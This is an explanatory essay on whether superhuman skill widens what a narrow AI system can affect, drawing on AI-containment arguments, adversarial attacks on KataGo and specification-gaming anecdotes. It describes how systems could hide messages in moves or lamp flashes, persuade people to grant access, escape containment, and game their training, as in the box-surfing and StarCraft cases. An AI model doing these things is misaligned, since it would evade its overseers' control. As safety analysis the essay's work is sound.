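# Whether Superhuman Competence Enlarges What a Narrow AI System Can Do

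## The question and the terms needed to answer it

A narrow AI system is a program built for one kind of task, such as playing Go, setting prices or running the cooling of a building. Some of these systems do their task far better than any person can. The task a system is described as doing is its nominal domain. People often infer from the nominal domain that the system is safe, assuming for example that a Go program can do no harm because it only plays Go. Researchers in AI safety disagree about whether that inference still holds once the system becomes superhuman at its task.

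On the capability view, a sufficiently competent system finds ways of acting that its designers never modelled, so its nominal domain does not limit the harm it can do. On the interface view, a system can act only through its interface, meaning every channel, intended or not, through which it affects the world or receives information from it. Restricting those channels therefore limits the system's effects, however competent it becomes.

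### The capability view

As an argument, the capability view runs like this:

1. Nearly every real task puts a system in contact with people, machines or software that nobody fully understands.
2. In such surroundings a more capable searcher finds plans that a less capable one misses, and some of these plans rest on facts the less capable one does not know.
3. Designers can rule out only the plans that they can think of and would recognise as workable.
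4. So a sufficiently capable system has plans open to it that its designers have not ruled out, whatever task they built it for.

The vocabulary comes mainly from Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. He calls a domain "rich" relative to human intelligence when it meets two conditions. First, its space of strategies is too large and irregular for people to search for all the best ones. Second, people cannot easily prove, from what they know of how the domain works, that some event is impossible or some goal is unreachable. Chess as a pure system of rules meets the first condition but arguably fails the second, since anyone can tell from the rules what a move can do to the board. In Yudkowsky's rough ordering, tic-tac-toe on a real table against a real person is richer than Go as a formal game.

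He lists ways to win a real-world game of chess to show how many options the physical setting adds. A player could choose a move that exploits this particular opponent's weaknesses, annoy the opponent, or offer candy in return for a win. A player could also drug or shoot the opponent, move the pieces while nobody is looking, bribe the referees, or sabotage the cameras so that the opponent appears to have cheated. A program could force badly designed circuits to work as a radio, get onto a nearby wireless network and build a smarter agent there. Most of these options need hands or money, so they are unavailable to a chess program whose only output is a move on a screen, although it can still pick the move most likely to confuse its opponent. The radio example is the relevant one for such a program because it suggests that the designers' list of outputs may be incomplete.

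From examples like these, Yudkowsky concludes that almost all real-world domains are rich, or might be for all anyone knows. Because "almost all" and "might be" are vague, he proposes that people assign every superintelligence at least a 1/3 probability of being "cognitively uncontainable" if its options are more complicated than those of a machine that only reports whether statements follow from the standard axioms of set theory. He chose this figure as a level of caution and did not calculate it. It applies to superintelligences, which outperform people at more or less everything, whereas a superhuman pricing program may outperform them only at pricing.

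An agent is cognitively uncontainable when people cannot think of all the strategies it might use. The familiar cause is superior skill. Arbital's *Cognitive uncontainability* explains that anyone who could predict every move of Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer, could play at least as well by making those moves. But an agent that is less competent than people overall can still surprise them by searching a part of the space that they find hard to think about. Most anecdotes about algorithms doing surprising things fit this description, which is more relevant to narrow systems. Tic-tac-toe, by contrast, is so small that a perfect player can only draw against a person who knows the basic strategies. The article adds that this holds only if the player cannot act outside the game, for example by turning its transistors into a radio and paying a bystander to punch its opponent.

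*Strong* uncontainability is a further step. A strongly uncontainable agent can use facts that people lack, so that they could not tell that its plan works even if they saw it in advance. For example, people in the 11th century who were asked how to cool a house might propose running river water over the surfaces inside, and they would understand that answer if someone else gave it. They would not recognise a sketch of an air conditioner as an answer at all, because it relies on electricity and on a relation between pressure and temperature that they do not know. This supports the third premise of the argument, because a reviewer who reads every plan still passes the ones that look like nonsense.

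Yudkowsky gives grounds on both sides. In favour, he points to domains that are rich and partly unknown, with human psychology as the main example. He also argues that the 10th century could not have contained the 20th, though people in both belonged to the same species, and that it would be odd if the present generation were the first to possess the true laws of the universe. Against, he points to well-understood domains such as chemistry. Chemists have observed its rules with great precision and know how they arise from molecular dynamics, so even an arbitrarily smart agent should not be able to turn lead into gold with non-radioactive reagents. He also cites the Fermi paradox, the puzzle that so large a universe shows no sign of other civilisations. Undiscovered physics that allowed faster-than-light travel would make this harder to explain, which is weak evidence that no agent will ever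 find such physics.

The chemistry example is more useful here than the Fermi paradox because it shows that people can sometimes bound the result of a strategy they could never have predicted, if they know the mechanics well enough. Yudkowsky leaves open whether restricting a computer's inputs and outputs could exclude human psychology and leave only options too few and too dull to matter. He asks whether the highest reasonable confidence in such a container would be closer to 20% or 80%.

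### The interface view

The opposing argument starts from the channels:

1. A system changes the world only by way of its interface.
2. What a channel can carry, and what it connects to, are facts about the channel and its surroundings, and they stay the same when a more competent system takes over the controls.
3. Designers can leave channels out, narrow them or put checks on them.
4. By doing so they can set a limit on the system's effects that holds at any level of competence.

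Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, use "affordances" for the extent of a system's possible actions. Their example is a person with locked-in syndrome, a near-total paralysis with an intact mind, who they say has zero affordances because even a very intelligent person in that state cannot act on the world. This is slightly too strong. Most patients can still blink or move their eyes up and down, and the French journalist Jean-Dominique Bauby dictated a memoir by blinking one eyelid while an assistant recited the alphabet. He could produce a published book through a channel that carried one signal at a time because another person patiently turned his signals into text.

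Bengio and colleagues see the same difficulty in computers. Even an AI system in a sandbox, a sealed computing environment, has some affordances because it interacts with its operators. They also think that confining a system to the internet restricts it little, given what human hackers have done and that the head of an organisation could now do the whole job remotely. They claim that dangerous agency requires affordances, goal-directedness and intelligence together, so removing any one of them would deal with most kinds of loss-of-control risk. For narrow systems that pursue goals, such as a self-driving car, they suggest limiting both knowledge and actions to the specialised domain. They say that such systems "might be operated safely" if these limitations make the risk small enough, but add that narrow systems might collude with one another.

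Drexler (2019) reaches the same conclusion by a different route in *Reframing Superintelligence*, which proposes thinking of advanced AI as a collection of services, each performing a bounded task. His example is a translation service that receives written text and outputs written text, after which the episode ends. A translator might benefit from deep knowledge of psychology, history and chemical engineering, and might reach a superintelligent level, yet Drexler considers the service safe. He argues that strong optimisation "acts as a strong constraint", because if developers optimise the system for both quality and efficiency, the optimisation removes any computation spent on something other than translating.

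This argument differs somewhat from the interface argument, although people tend to group the two together. A translator with bad intentions could do a good deal through the text that people read, but Drexler gives a reason to think that the system would not look for ways to do so. That is a claim about propensity, meaning whether a system tends to use a route that it is able to use. It depends on how developers train the system and what they reward, whereas the protection from a sealed box would not depend on training. Drexler himself proposes studying how evolutionary pressures could produce "perverse strategic behavior" in systems that nominally are not agents.

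The most practical version comes from Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation. In a report for policymakers known as the *Loss of Control Playbook*, Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025) observe that experts do not agree on which capabilities would let a system escape human control, or at what level. They advise working instead on three factors outside the system: deployment context, affordances and permissions. Deployment context matters because a system that transliterates archive documents for an army poses a different risk from one that helps to select targets. Affordances are the environmental resources and opportunities for affecting the world that a system has available, and permissions are the authorisations to use them. A system might have technical access to a social media site so that it can read posts, but lack permission to publish any.

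For each affordance, Stix and colleagues advise policymakers to check that the task needs it, to consider "every action that an affordance could enable", and to limit it accordingly. The advice is sound, but according to the capability view, people cannot complete the middle step. The Playbook partly concedes this, warning that much more advanced systems may persuade people to grant them further access or may get around the limits in ways that nobody can currently foresee. It also expects economic and strategic pressure to widen access anyway. Its recommendations are therefore for the present and the near future. None of the writers on this side defends the fourth step of the interface argument without reservation.

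### A proposed prohibition that turns on the answer

The disagreement matters for a proposal in Keep the Future Human, where the physicist Anthony Aguirre argues that developers must not build systems that combine high intelligence, generality and autonomy until they can guarantee that such systems are secure. Systems with fewer of these properties would stay available as tools. The chapter *Engineering the future* puts three examples in the least problematic group: an auction-bidding bot, which is only autonomous; a small language model, which is only general; and AlphaGo, the program that beat the best human Go players, which Aguirre calls "capable but narrow and very controllable". Systems with two of the properties are riskier and take major effort to manage.

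If the capability view is right, the description of AlphaGo conflates two separate properties. "Narrow" describes the nominal domain, while "controllable" is a claim about effects, and a highly capable system could be narrow without being controllable. A test that counts properties would then pass some dangerous systems. If the interface view is right, the test has a different gap. It doesn't account for what the system connects to, except to the extent that autonomy covers it, and it might block a very general system that is safe because it can act only through a very small channel.

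Aguirre relies on more than the count. He says a tool can still be dangerous (he compares a chainsaw with a pet tiger), and he wants guarantees that limit the scope of action of any autonomous system. Keep the Future Human defines a guarantee as a probability for some event plus a reason to believe that number. Engineers in other safety-critical fields already compute and publish such numbers, for instance the mean time between failures. Aguirre hopes to get close to zero failures through formal verification, which means proving mathematically that a program has some property, such as that a human can shut it down. Programmers can already do this for short programs and simple properties, but he admits that extending it to AI itself is very ambitious. With or without formal verification, a guarantee about scope of action has to refer to some set of things the system could bring about, and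 that set can be defined in more than one way.

### Four sets

As a working definition, a *command* is one signal that a system can send through its intended output, such as a move, a price or a line of text. $C$ is the set of commands, and $C^n$ is the set of all sequences of $n$ commands. Given fixed surroundings, each sequence $\sigma$ has a result $f(\sigma)$ that it would actually produce and a result $g(\sigma)$ that the designers believe it would produce.

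- The modelled outcomes are $M = \{g(\sigma) : \sigma \in C^n\}$, the results that the designers believe the commands can produce.
- The reachable outcomes are $R = \{f(\sigma) : \sigma \in C^n\}$, the results that some sequence of commands would in fact produce, whether or not anyone knows of it.
- The effective action space of a system $s$ is $E_s = \{f(\sigma) \in R : s \text{ can find } \sigma \text{ and carry it out}\}$.

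The definition of $E_s$ picks its members out of $R$, so $E_s \subseteq R$ for every system, at any level of capability. Capability here means how well a system finds and carries out plans that achieve its objective, including the knowledge it can draw on. Greater capability enlarges $E_s$ only within $R$.

The modelled outcomes, $M$, have no such fixed place, because designers may believe in results that cannot occur and overlook results that can. On the capability view, the effective action space, $E_s$, comes to include outcomes outside $M$ as capability grows. On the interface view, $E_s$ stays inside $R$, whose boundary the channels and the surroundings determine. Both views can be true of the same system. Likewise, the consequence ceiling over $E_s$, meaning the worst outcome in that set, can rise with capability but cannot exceed the ceiling over $R$. The ceiling over $R$ also covers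 accidents, since an incompetent system may stumble into an outcome that it could never have found on purpose.

$R$ is larger than it looks for two reasons. First, it includes whatever the system could do through channels it acquires along the way. If some sequence of emails would persuade an administrator to hand over a password, then everything the system could do with that password was in $R$ before it sent the first email. Second, $R$ depends on $n$. A faster system sends more commands in the same time, so it may be able to reach more outcomes in an hour or a day, even though each command is as simple as before. Speed is therefore an exception to the rule that competence does not change $R$, and a designer who relies on a narrow channel also needs to limit the rate of commands.

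A side channel is a physical or software effect that carries influence or information although nobody designed it to. If a command has an unintended effect, $R$ already includes it, because $f$ records what would actually happen. But a processor also draws power and gives off radio noise while it computes, even when it sends no command. Where these effects matter, the analysis has to count the processor's internal signals as commands too.

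The closest match to these sets in the literature is in *A Causal Framework for AI Regulation and Auditing*, by Sharkey, Ní Ghuidhir and colleagues. The paper distinguishes a system's absolute capabilities (what it could do given any affordances), its contextual capabilities (what it could do right now) and its reachable capabilities (what it could do right now, plus what it could do with affordances it can obtain from where it is). A chatbot in cold storage has the absolute capability to converse but no contextual capabilities. If a language model cannot add two six-digit numbers but can open a web browser and find a calculator, the sum is within its reachable capabilities. Reachable capabilities correspond roughly to $E_s$. The paper has no counterpart to $R$, the set the interface view needs, which does not depend on how clever the system is.

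The word "affordance" is used in two senses. The psychologist James Gibson coined it for the possibilities of action that an environment offers to a particular agent. *What can I do here?* (Khetarpal, Ahmed and colleagues, 2020) borrows his example that water affords swimming to a fish but not to a land animal. It formally defines affordances as a set of pairs, each made up of a situation and an action that achieves its intended result there to within a set tolerance. An agent next to the left wall of a grid has a "move left" command but no affordance of moving left. Affordances in this sense vary with the agent, whereas policy papers such as the Playbook use the word for access that somebody grants, which depends on the interface.

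### A lamp with a switch

One example is a controller that can only switch a lamp on or off, once a second, in a room with a window onto the street. It has two commands, so ten steps give $2^{10} = 1{,}024$ possible sequences. The designers model two outcomes, a light room and a dark room.

A neighbour across the street can see the window. Each of the 1,024 sequences makes a different pattern of light, and if the neighbour knows a code that uses five on-or-off signals per letter, the controller can send two letters in ten seconds. A simple timer would never do this. A competent controller with some knowledge of neighbours and codes could, so the message is in its effective action space, although it was never among the modelled outcomes. Whether the controller would send it is again a matter of propensity. If it switched the light a thousand times a second and the neighbour had a fast enough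 camera, it could send 12,000 letters in a minute, or about four pages of text. A neighbour who read a plea for help might then plug the controller into a telephone.

Suppose someone closes an opaque shutter over the window. All 1,024 sequences now look the same from the street, however competent the controller is. The flashes are no longer in $R$, so they cannot be in $E_s$ for any controller. The interface view works best in cases like this. The person who closed the shutter did not need to know the code or guess what message the controller might send.

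That person did need to know that the window was the only way out for the signals. If the switch is a relay that clicks, the neighbour on the other side of the wall can hear the same ten signals. Each flash also changes the load on the building's wiring, where a meter could record it. Shutters can even add to the reachable outcomes, because a hot filament bulb that burns all night close to a wooden shutter may set it alight. Counting the commands does not reveal these effects either. With fixed surroundings and no chance involved, ten binary steps can lead to at most 1,024 outcomes, but that limit does not restrict how bad each outcome can be. If the same switch controlled a floodgate, a single command could drown someone.

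Both views accept that a boundary exists, but they disagree about whether designers can know that the reachable outcomes are few and mild. Knowledge of the mechanics, like what chemists know about lead and gold, is much stronger evidence on this point than a long record of uneventful operation, and so is a tested physical barrier. Both bear directly on $R$, while the record bears mainly on the effective action space of the systems that people have run so far. For example, a year in which a simple timer sends no messages to the neighbour is poor evidence about what a better controller could do with the same lamp.

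## Go and chess engines that play within fixed rules

Board-game engines are the best evidence for the interface view because they vary enormously in skill, yet no engine can add to its commands, however well it plays. On each turn in Go, a player places a stone on one of the board's 361 points or passes, so an engine has at most 362 commands, leaving resignation aside. A chess move names a start square and a destination, so there are at most 64 × 63 = 4,032 of them, plus a choice of piece when a pawn promotes.

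### Skill rose while the commands stayed the same

DeepMind's AlphaGo learned from records of human games and then from games against itself. In March 2016 it beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players, 4–1. Its successor, AlphaGo Zero, started from random moves and learned only by self-play, going from beginner to far stronger than any human in 40 days of training. AlphaZero extended the method to chess and shogi, a Japanese relative of chess. Other programmers have since built open-source engines on the same principles, such as KataGo for Go and Leela Chess Zero for chess.

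Go and chess engines have kept improving. In Go, the weaker player can start with extra stones on the board to even out a difference in strength. According to Chosun Online's *AIに勝った「人間の囲碁」* (2026), the AlphaGo of 2016 would need about three such stones to play level with today's KataGo, and no professional now expects to beat an engine without a handicap. In July 2026 the top-ranked player, Shin Jin-seo, beat KataGo 2–1 with two stones, a head start of about 18 points. According to The Korea Times' *Humans strike back* (2026), some analysts had thought that even six stones might be necessary, so the gap may be smaller than people assumed. But the match was only three games, and Shin would not claim that he could win consistently with that handicap. In chess, the developers of Stockfish, the leading engine, measured an improvement of up to 44 rating points from version 18 to version 19.

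The most famous surprise was move 37 of AlphaGo's second game against Lee. It was a shoulder hit, a stone placed diagonally above an enemy stone, on the fifth line from the edge. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) reprints an account by David Silver, who led the AlphaGo project. He recalls that players learn from a very young age to use this move only on the third or fourth line, and that some people watching thought the person placing AlphaGo's stones had made a mistake. The stone became part of a pattern in the centre that won the game.

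AlphaGo's Move 37 was a new strategy but not a new action in the sense that matters for safety. A new action would produce a result that the designers had not modelled, as a sequence of moves would if it crashed the software keeping score. Any beginner, or a program playing at random, could have put a stone where AlphaGo did, though AlphaGo had found a good reason to put one there. The result was a win at Go, which the designers had modelled from the start.

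The engines' corner play in Go also had an effect beyond their own games, but only because people studied and copied it. Go players have refined standard corner sequences, called joseki, over thousands of years. Silver says that AlphaGo Zero rediscovered all the human joseki, then dropped some in favour of its own. People now study and use these. In his second game against KataGo, Shin chose a 53-move sequence that professionals call the "AlphaGo joseki". According to International Business Times' *Go World No. 1 Shin Jin-seo Shocks AI KataGo With 4.5-Point Win*, it settled about a quarter of the board early and left KataGo fewer ways to complicate the game.

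### Why the engines did nothing but play

No Go engine is known to have used its moves for anything except playing Go. This has at least three possible explanations: the interface carried only moves, the engine had no information about anything beyond the board, and training rewarded only winning. All three were true of AlphaGo and remain true of KataGo, so these engines' behavior does not show which of the conditions was necessary.

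KataGo has almost no information about anything outside the game. Its network receives the position, plus some hand-made features such as which moves the rule against repeating a position forbids. Nothing in its training refers to money, electricity or the person it is playing, so it could not plan to persuade anyone even if it had an email account. It trains in simulated games, so no event outside the board has ever earned it a reward. It also learns to predict things like who will own each point at the end, but those predictions only speed up training and do not select moves.

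If a system with broad knowledge, such as a large language model, used the same move-only interface, the explanation from ignorance would no longer apply. The explanation from reward would become doubtful, because the system would have acquired its tendencies from many other tasks before it played Go, and someone would have to check what those tendencies are. The explanation from the interface would still hold, since the system would still have only 362 commands.

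A Go engine can do more than play Go, because its choice of moves can also carry a message. One choice among 362 options (361 points plus a pass) carries $\log_2 362 \approx 8.5$ bits, so 100 moves carry at most 850 bits, or 170 letters at five bits per letter. Sending that much would mean ignoring the game, and the number of free points shrinks as the board fills. An engine that also had to win might choose between two equally good moves each turn, which would still let it send 100 bits, or 20 letters, to an onlooker who knew the code. It could also send information by varying how long it spends on each move, unless the software releases moves at fixed intervals.

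These messages are among KataGo's reachable outcomes today, but they are outside its effective action space because it has no information about letters or readers. A designer who doesn't want to rely on that lack of information can send the moves to an automatic scorer that passes on only who won, so that at most one bit per game reaches the outside world.

### Legal moves that beat KataGo

In an ordinary game the opponent also sees every move, and a move can be good because of its effect on that opponent. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained programs to beat KataGo using only legal stones and passes. The attacking program played against frozen copies of KataGo, starting with early versions and moving to stronger ones as it began to win, and learned only from its own turns. An engine normally looks ahead as if its opponent would choose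 moves the same way it does. The attacking program instead used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies, although it couldn't inspect the network's weights.

The researchers' first attacker got KataGo, playing without look-ahead, to pass too early. The attacker then passed as well, which ended the game while KataGo was behind under the scoring rules used for computer Go. It won 99.9% of its games after training with 0.13% of the computing power used to train KataGo. The researchers then barred KataGo from passing until a pass could no longer change the result, and the attacker lost all 1,000 games against this version.

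A second attacker, trained against the repaired version, leads KataGo into building a large ring-shaped group of stones and then captures the whole group. It won 97.3% of 1,000 games against KataGo at 4,096 visits, roughly the number of positions the search examines per move. At that setting, KataGo is already much stronger than the best human players. At ten million visits, which take over an hour per move on high-end consumer hardware, the attacker still won 72% of 50 games. KataGo typically estimated its chance of winning at above 99% for most of the game, and the estimate often fell sharply just one move before the capture.

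The attacking program is bad at Go and loses to amateurs. Kellin Pelrine, the Go expert among the researchers, studied its games and then won more than 90% of his own games against a top-ranked KataGo bot on a public server, without computer help. He also won after giving the bot nine handicap stones, an advantage with which a professional would almost never lose to anyone.

KataGo's developers responded in December 2022 by starting 0.08% of its training games from positions in which the ring attack was under way. This stopped the original attacker. Wang and colleagues then trained it further, and it won 47% of 400 games against a KataGo network from May 2023. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested this defence again along with two others, each time against attackers trained specifically to beat it. At 65,536 visits per move, the attackers won:

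- 56% of games against a May 2024 network, after KataGo's developers had added more attack positions to its training;
- 42% against a version that had gone through nine alternating rounds of attack and defence;
- 78% against an engine built on a vision transformer, a different type of neural network from KataGo's.

The defences made attacks harder. One attacker, trained with less than 5% of the defender's computing power, beat the nine-round version in 81% of games at 512 visits but in only 4% at 4,096. But the attackers also found a trick that doesn't involve a ring, in which KataGo needlessly gives away two stones and then cannot recapture because the repetition rule forbids it.

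These seem to be the latest published tests, so it is uncertain whether the weakness remains in 2026. The KataGo project released stronger networks in March and April 2026, and nobody appears to have published a comparable attack on them. Their greater strength is poor evidence that the weakness has been fixed, because large earlier gains in strength did not remove it.

A much weaker Go program could find this weakness because it only had to beat one fixed opponent. It could try the same idea against that opponent thousands of times and play in ways that would lose to other opponents. Because Tseng and colleagues found the same flaw in a different network design, they suspect that self-play causes it. When KataGo plays a copy of itself, both sides misjudge rings in the same way, so neither learns to create them and exploit the mistake. In Keep the Future Human, Aguirre allows that narrow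 systems may have exploitable weaknesses because they are narrow. Here, the narrow range of opponents in training seems to matter more than the narrow range of tasks.

This complicates the capability view's premise that a more capable searcher finds plans that a less capable one misses, because capability depends on the objective. The attacker is better than KataGo at beating KataGo but worse at winning games of Go in general, so neither program's effective action space contains the other's. People therefore can't discover every reachable plan by watching the strongest available engine play. Enthusiasts and professionals had used KataGo for years, and as far as Wang and colleagues know, no one had exploited the ring. That supports the capability view's claim that designers overlook workable plans, but it also means that the most skilled system need not be the one that finds them.

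### Chess engines that give odds

While the ring attack exploits a program, some versions of Leela Chess Zero exploit people's mistakes in games played at odds, where the engine starts without one or more of its pieces. An engine without its queen loses against perfect replies whatever it plays, so if it assumes such replies, it has little basis for preferring one move to another. Larry Kaufman, a grandmaster who runs the odds versions as bots on a public chess site, explains in Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Tournament in Jerusalem* (2025) that they instead assume an opponent just strong enough to score 50% at the given handicap. Such an opponent makes mistakes, so a move that makes mistakes more likely is worth playing.

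Leela Chess Zero's *fine tuning lc0 network for odds games* (2024) reports that the engine, playing without a knight, beat the grandmaster Aleksandr Lenderman by 14 wins to 2, with 2 draws. Hikaru Nakamura, one of the world's best fast players, lost 14–2 at knight odds and 9.5–4.5 at rook odds, according to Kaufman's *Hikaru completes trilogy with Leela*. In March 2026 Kaufman offered $300 to the first strong titled player to come out ahead over 30 fast games in which the engine gave up its queen in return for a knight. Several grandmasters tried and failed before Jeffery Xiong won by 20 to 14, according to Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Challenges on Lichess* (2026).

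The games in Jerusalem were a harder test for the engine, because the people had 90 minutes each plus 30 seconds per move while the engine moved quickly. Playing without a rook, it won 18 games, drew 8 and lost 5 against players ranging from strong amateurs to an international master. Kaufman attributes its wins to positions so complicated that people eventually overlook something. Everyone who beat it had an accuracy of at least 97%, as measured by Stockfish, and some players lost with more than 90%. One player writes in *Some data from LeelaPieceOdds* that facing it is like "playing chess while tired".

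Yudkowsky's list of ways to win a real chess game includes choosing a move that exploits the opponent's weaknesses, and these engines do a version of this with ordinary legal moves. They do it without any knowledge of psychology, because a model of a player who errs at a certain rate is enough. A system's ignorance of the world outside the board therefore protects people less than it seemed to, since the system can still take advantage of human limits. More thinking time helps the human players, so slower time controls can reduce the engine's effect on people without any change to the engine. At rook odds, the engine performed at a rating of about 2909 in fast games against top-50 grandmasters and about 2321 in the slow games in Jerusalem.

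### What limits the consequences

Someone who falls into one of these traps usually loses nothing more than a game of chess, because the software accepts only legal moves and little of importance depends on the result. The engine's limited knowledge and its training also make some outcomes unlikely, but a developer could change both without changing the interface.

The second of those facts sometimes fails. A player who secretly receives moves from an engine can win a tournament and its prize money, which is why Kaufman would not pay his $300 to anyone suspected of using one. The player needs only a legal move from the engine at each turn. Moves that would win the tournament were always among the reachable outcomes, but a weak program could not find them and a modern one can. The worst outcome in the effective action space therefore became worse as skill increased, although nobody added a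 command. That outcome depends on a person carrying the moves to the board, and tournament organisers try to prevent this by banning phones from the playing hall. The ban does not have to change when a stronger engine comes out.

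## Video-game agents that exploit faults in the program

Chess software can check every move against a short list of rules, so its designers know what each command does to the board. In a game with simulated physics, the programmers decide how a push changes an object's speed and what happens when two objects collide, but nobody works out in advance where thousands of pushes in a row will lead. An agent may therefore find results that the programmers did not intend, using only the commands they gave it.

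### Hide-and-seek

The best-known experiment of this kind is OpenAI's *Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula* (Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues, 2019), which trained two teams of agents to play hide-and-seek in a simulated arena with movable boxes, two ramps and randomly placed walls. At each step, the hiders gain a point if no seeker can see any of them and lose a point otherwise. The seekers get the opposite score. The reward does not depend directly on the boxes or ramps. Each game lasts 240 steps, and the seekers cannot move for the first 40%, which gives the hiders time to prepare.

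An agent has three kinds of command, which it can combine. It can push or turn itself, hold on to the nearest object in front of it, or lock an object in place so that only its own team can unlock it. These commands stayed the same throughout training, while the strategies changed:

| Strategy | Approximate total episodes when it appeared |
|---|---|
| Seekers chase and hiders run away | Early in training |
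| Hiders build forts from boxes and lock them | 25 million |
| Seekers use ramps to jump into the forts | 100 million |
| Hiders drag the ramps to the edge of the arena and lock them | 110 million |
| Seekers "surf" to the forts on top of boxes | 380 million |
| Hiders lock every box before building | After surfing |

The researchers had expected the locked ramps to end the sequence, but the seekers learned to bring a box to a locked ramp, climb onto the box and ride it to the fort. This works because the move command applies a force to an agent even when it is off the floor, so an agent standing on a box can hold on to the box, push itself forward and take the box along.

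Hiders also got rid of ramps by pushing them into a corner at just the right angle, where the simulator let them pass through the wall, according to an OpenAI explanation reprinted by Dharna and colleagues. Baker and colleagues do not say how many episodes this took. In an early version without a boundary, hiders picked up something to hide behind and ran away with it indefinitely, until the researchers added walls and a penalty for leaving the arena. In a variant where hiders had to protect food, the researchers expected them to build a large fort around it. Instead, the hiders pushed the immobile seekers into a corner during the preparation time and boxed them in. The researchers had not thought of using the boxes this way, but the plan did not rely on a fault in the physics.

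Surfing was among the reachable outcomes from the first episode, because the same pushes and grabs would have worked for any agent that happened to send them. Training enlarged the effective action space to include surfing. The agents gained a new affordance, in Gibson's sense, because they could now use a box to travel, although nobody had given them more access.

Baker and colleagues report no case of a seeker unlocking a ramp that hiders had locked, over hundreds of millions of episodes. The seekers used the ramp where it stood, so it was wrong to assume that a locked ramp at the edge of the arena was of no use to them.

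### How far training time can stand for capability

The table shows only roughly how new ways of acting relate to capability. The agents did improve at hide-and-seek, and the later strategies need longer and more exact sequences of commands, but the number of episodes is an imperfect measure of capability for several reasons.

The opponents changed at the same time. While the seekers could still use the ramps freely, they had little to gain from surfing, so its absence at 100 million episodes doesn't show that they were unable to learn it. The hiders made it necessary at about 110 million. Some of the delay after that probably reflects how hard surfing is to discover, but the experiment cannot separate this difficulty from the lack of an incentive.

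Training also improved some abilities and not others. Baker and colleagues took agents from each of the six stages and trained them further on separate tests. Agents from the last stage did 20% better than agents from the first on a memory test in which an agent has to lock a box and return to its starting point. Agents from the first stage did about as well as the rest in tests of building things with boxes, although they had not yet learned to use tools in the game. They were also the best at tracking how many boxes had gone out of sight, an ability that later agents lost.

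The same amount of play can also lead to different results, depending on the training setup. The agents update their behaviour from batches of experience, and with the two smallest batch sizes they never learned to lock ramps in the episodes allowed. When the researchers removed the walls and reduced other random variation in the arena, only two stages appeared. Training time is therefore a fair proxy for skill at this game against these opponents within a single training setup, but a poor proxy for general competence. The experiment supports the capability view's claim that better search can reveal unplanned uses of a fixed set of commands, but it does not show how quickly such uses appear as a system becomes more capable.

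### Agents that let another program fight

Finding a fault does not always take much skill. Dharna and colleagues include an account by Jakob Foerster, one of the researchers behind the StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge, a test in which separate learning agents each control one unit in a small battle in the strategy game StarCraft II. The agents' rewards were rising, so the researchers thought the agents were learning to fight. When the researchers watched the battles, they saw the units running out of the area in which the agents had control. The software then handed the units back to the game's built-in AI, which was fairly good at fighting and won the battles for them. The researchers fixed this by changing what happens at the boundary.

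Running away is much easier than learning to coordinate an attack. These agents achieved results beyond their own ability because they could trigger a more competent program, much as a language model that is bad at arithmetic can use a calculator. So keeping a system incompetent at a task does not keep the results of competence at that task out of its effective action space. The designers also have to know which other programs its commands can start.

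### An agent that beat an imitation of Doom

In another case from the collection, the agent's trick worked only in training. In 2018, David Ha and Jürgen Schmidhuber trained neural networks to imitate part of the video game Doom. One network compressed each picture into a short code, and another predicted what would come next. They then trained a small controller entirely inside this imitation, where monsters threw fireballs at it. The controller found ways of moving that stopped the monsters from firing or made fireballs disappear as they began to form.

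The trick does not work in the real game, so a controller that relies on it fails there. The imitation made wrong predictions about situations unlike those it had learned from. The controller also received the predicting network's internal memory, which gave it more information than a Doom player gets and made errors easier to find.

The controller's commands had different results in the imitation and in Doom, so the fault enlarged its effective action space only in the imitation. Better optimisation against a flawed model can thus make a system less effective in the world the model represents. This is bad for a designer who wants a good player, but it does not make the player more dangerous. The StarCraft agents, by contrast, exploited the software that decided their battles.

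### Whether stronger optimisers break more constraints

Dharna and colleagues argue from their cases that the abilities of modern AI models can "supercharge" these failures, and that nobody can guarantee safe deployment if AI can get around guardrails in creative ways. If they are right, constraints become less reliable as optimisers become more capable.

The evidence consists of 26 anecdotes covering the work of over 100 researchers, and 16 of them are told for the first time by the scientists involved. The anecdotes are good evidence that such things happen in many parts of machine learning, and the first-hand accounts make the details more trustworthy. They are weak evidence of how often such things happen, because researchers remember and submit the surprising runs, and nobody counted the runs in which an agent stayed within its limits. The collection also does not compare weaker and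 stronger optimisers in the same environment, as the conclusion requires.

Some of the anecdotes suggest that a loosely specified environment matters more than a strong optimiser. In one, researchers removed the rule that ends a run when a simulated walking robot's torso drops too low. The robot fell over and moved along on its hips, with its feet rarely touching the ground. An older evolutionary algorithm, which improves designs by random variation and selection, had found a similar trick with a six-legged robot that flipped onto its back. Another evolved a circuit that picked up radio signals from nearby computers. None of these programs had any information about the world beyond its task.

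The comparison of batch sizes in hide-and-seek comes closer to a proper test, though it covers only one environment. The environment and commands stayed the same, and larger-scale training led to strategies that smaller-scale training never reached. Comparing today's language models with older agents would not settle the matter either, because the language models usually have far more channels, and the extra access could explain a rise in failures. A better test would put systems of several capability levels in the same environment and count every run.

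The claim is plausible for constraints that rest on what designers expect an agent to do, such as stay and fight. It does not follow for constraints that the software enforces whatever the agent tries, such as the lock in hide-and-seek. Whether those constraints hold depends on whether the software does what its programmers think it does.

### A console controlled through its buttons

People have found much deeper faults in games than any of these agents did. One example is in Super Mario World, a game for the Super Nintendo, a console from 1990. The controller has 12 buttons, counting the four directions, and the console reads them about 60 times a second, so one controller supplies at most about 720 bits, or 90 bytes, per second. The designers treated these signals as ways to run, jump and use menus. In this case, the players take the place of the AI system, button presses are their commands,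 and the console is part of their surroundings.

Masterjun's *Submission #4156* (January 2014) presents a "total control" run of Super Mario World that lasts less than two and a half minutes. According to TASVideos, a site that collects such recordings, he programmed some simple games into Super Mario World using only controller input. People usually prepare these recordings on an emulator, a program that imitates the console and lets them stop at every frame, go back and try again. The finished list of button presses can then control a real console, as Masterjun's did at a speedrunning event. Two years later, the player SethBling did something similar by hand. Digital Trends' *Speedrunner transforms Super Mario World into Flappy Bird without hacking tools* describes how he turned the game into a copy of Flappy Bird using only the cartridge, the console and a controller.

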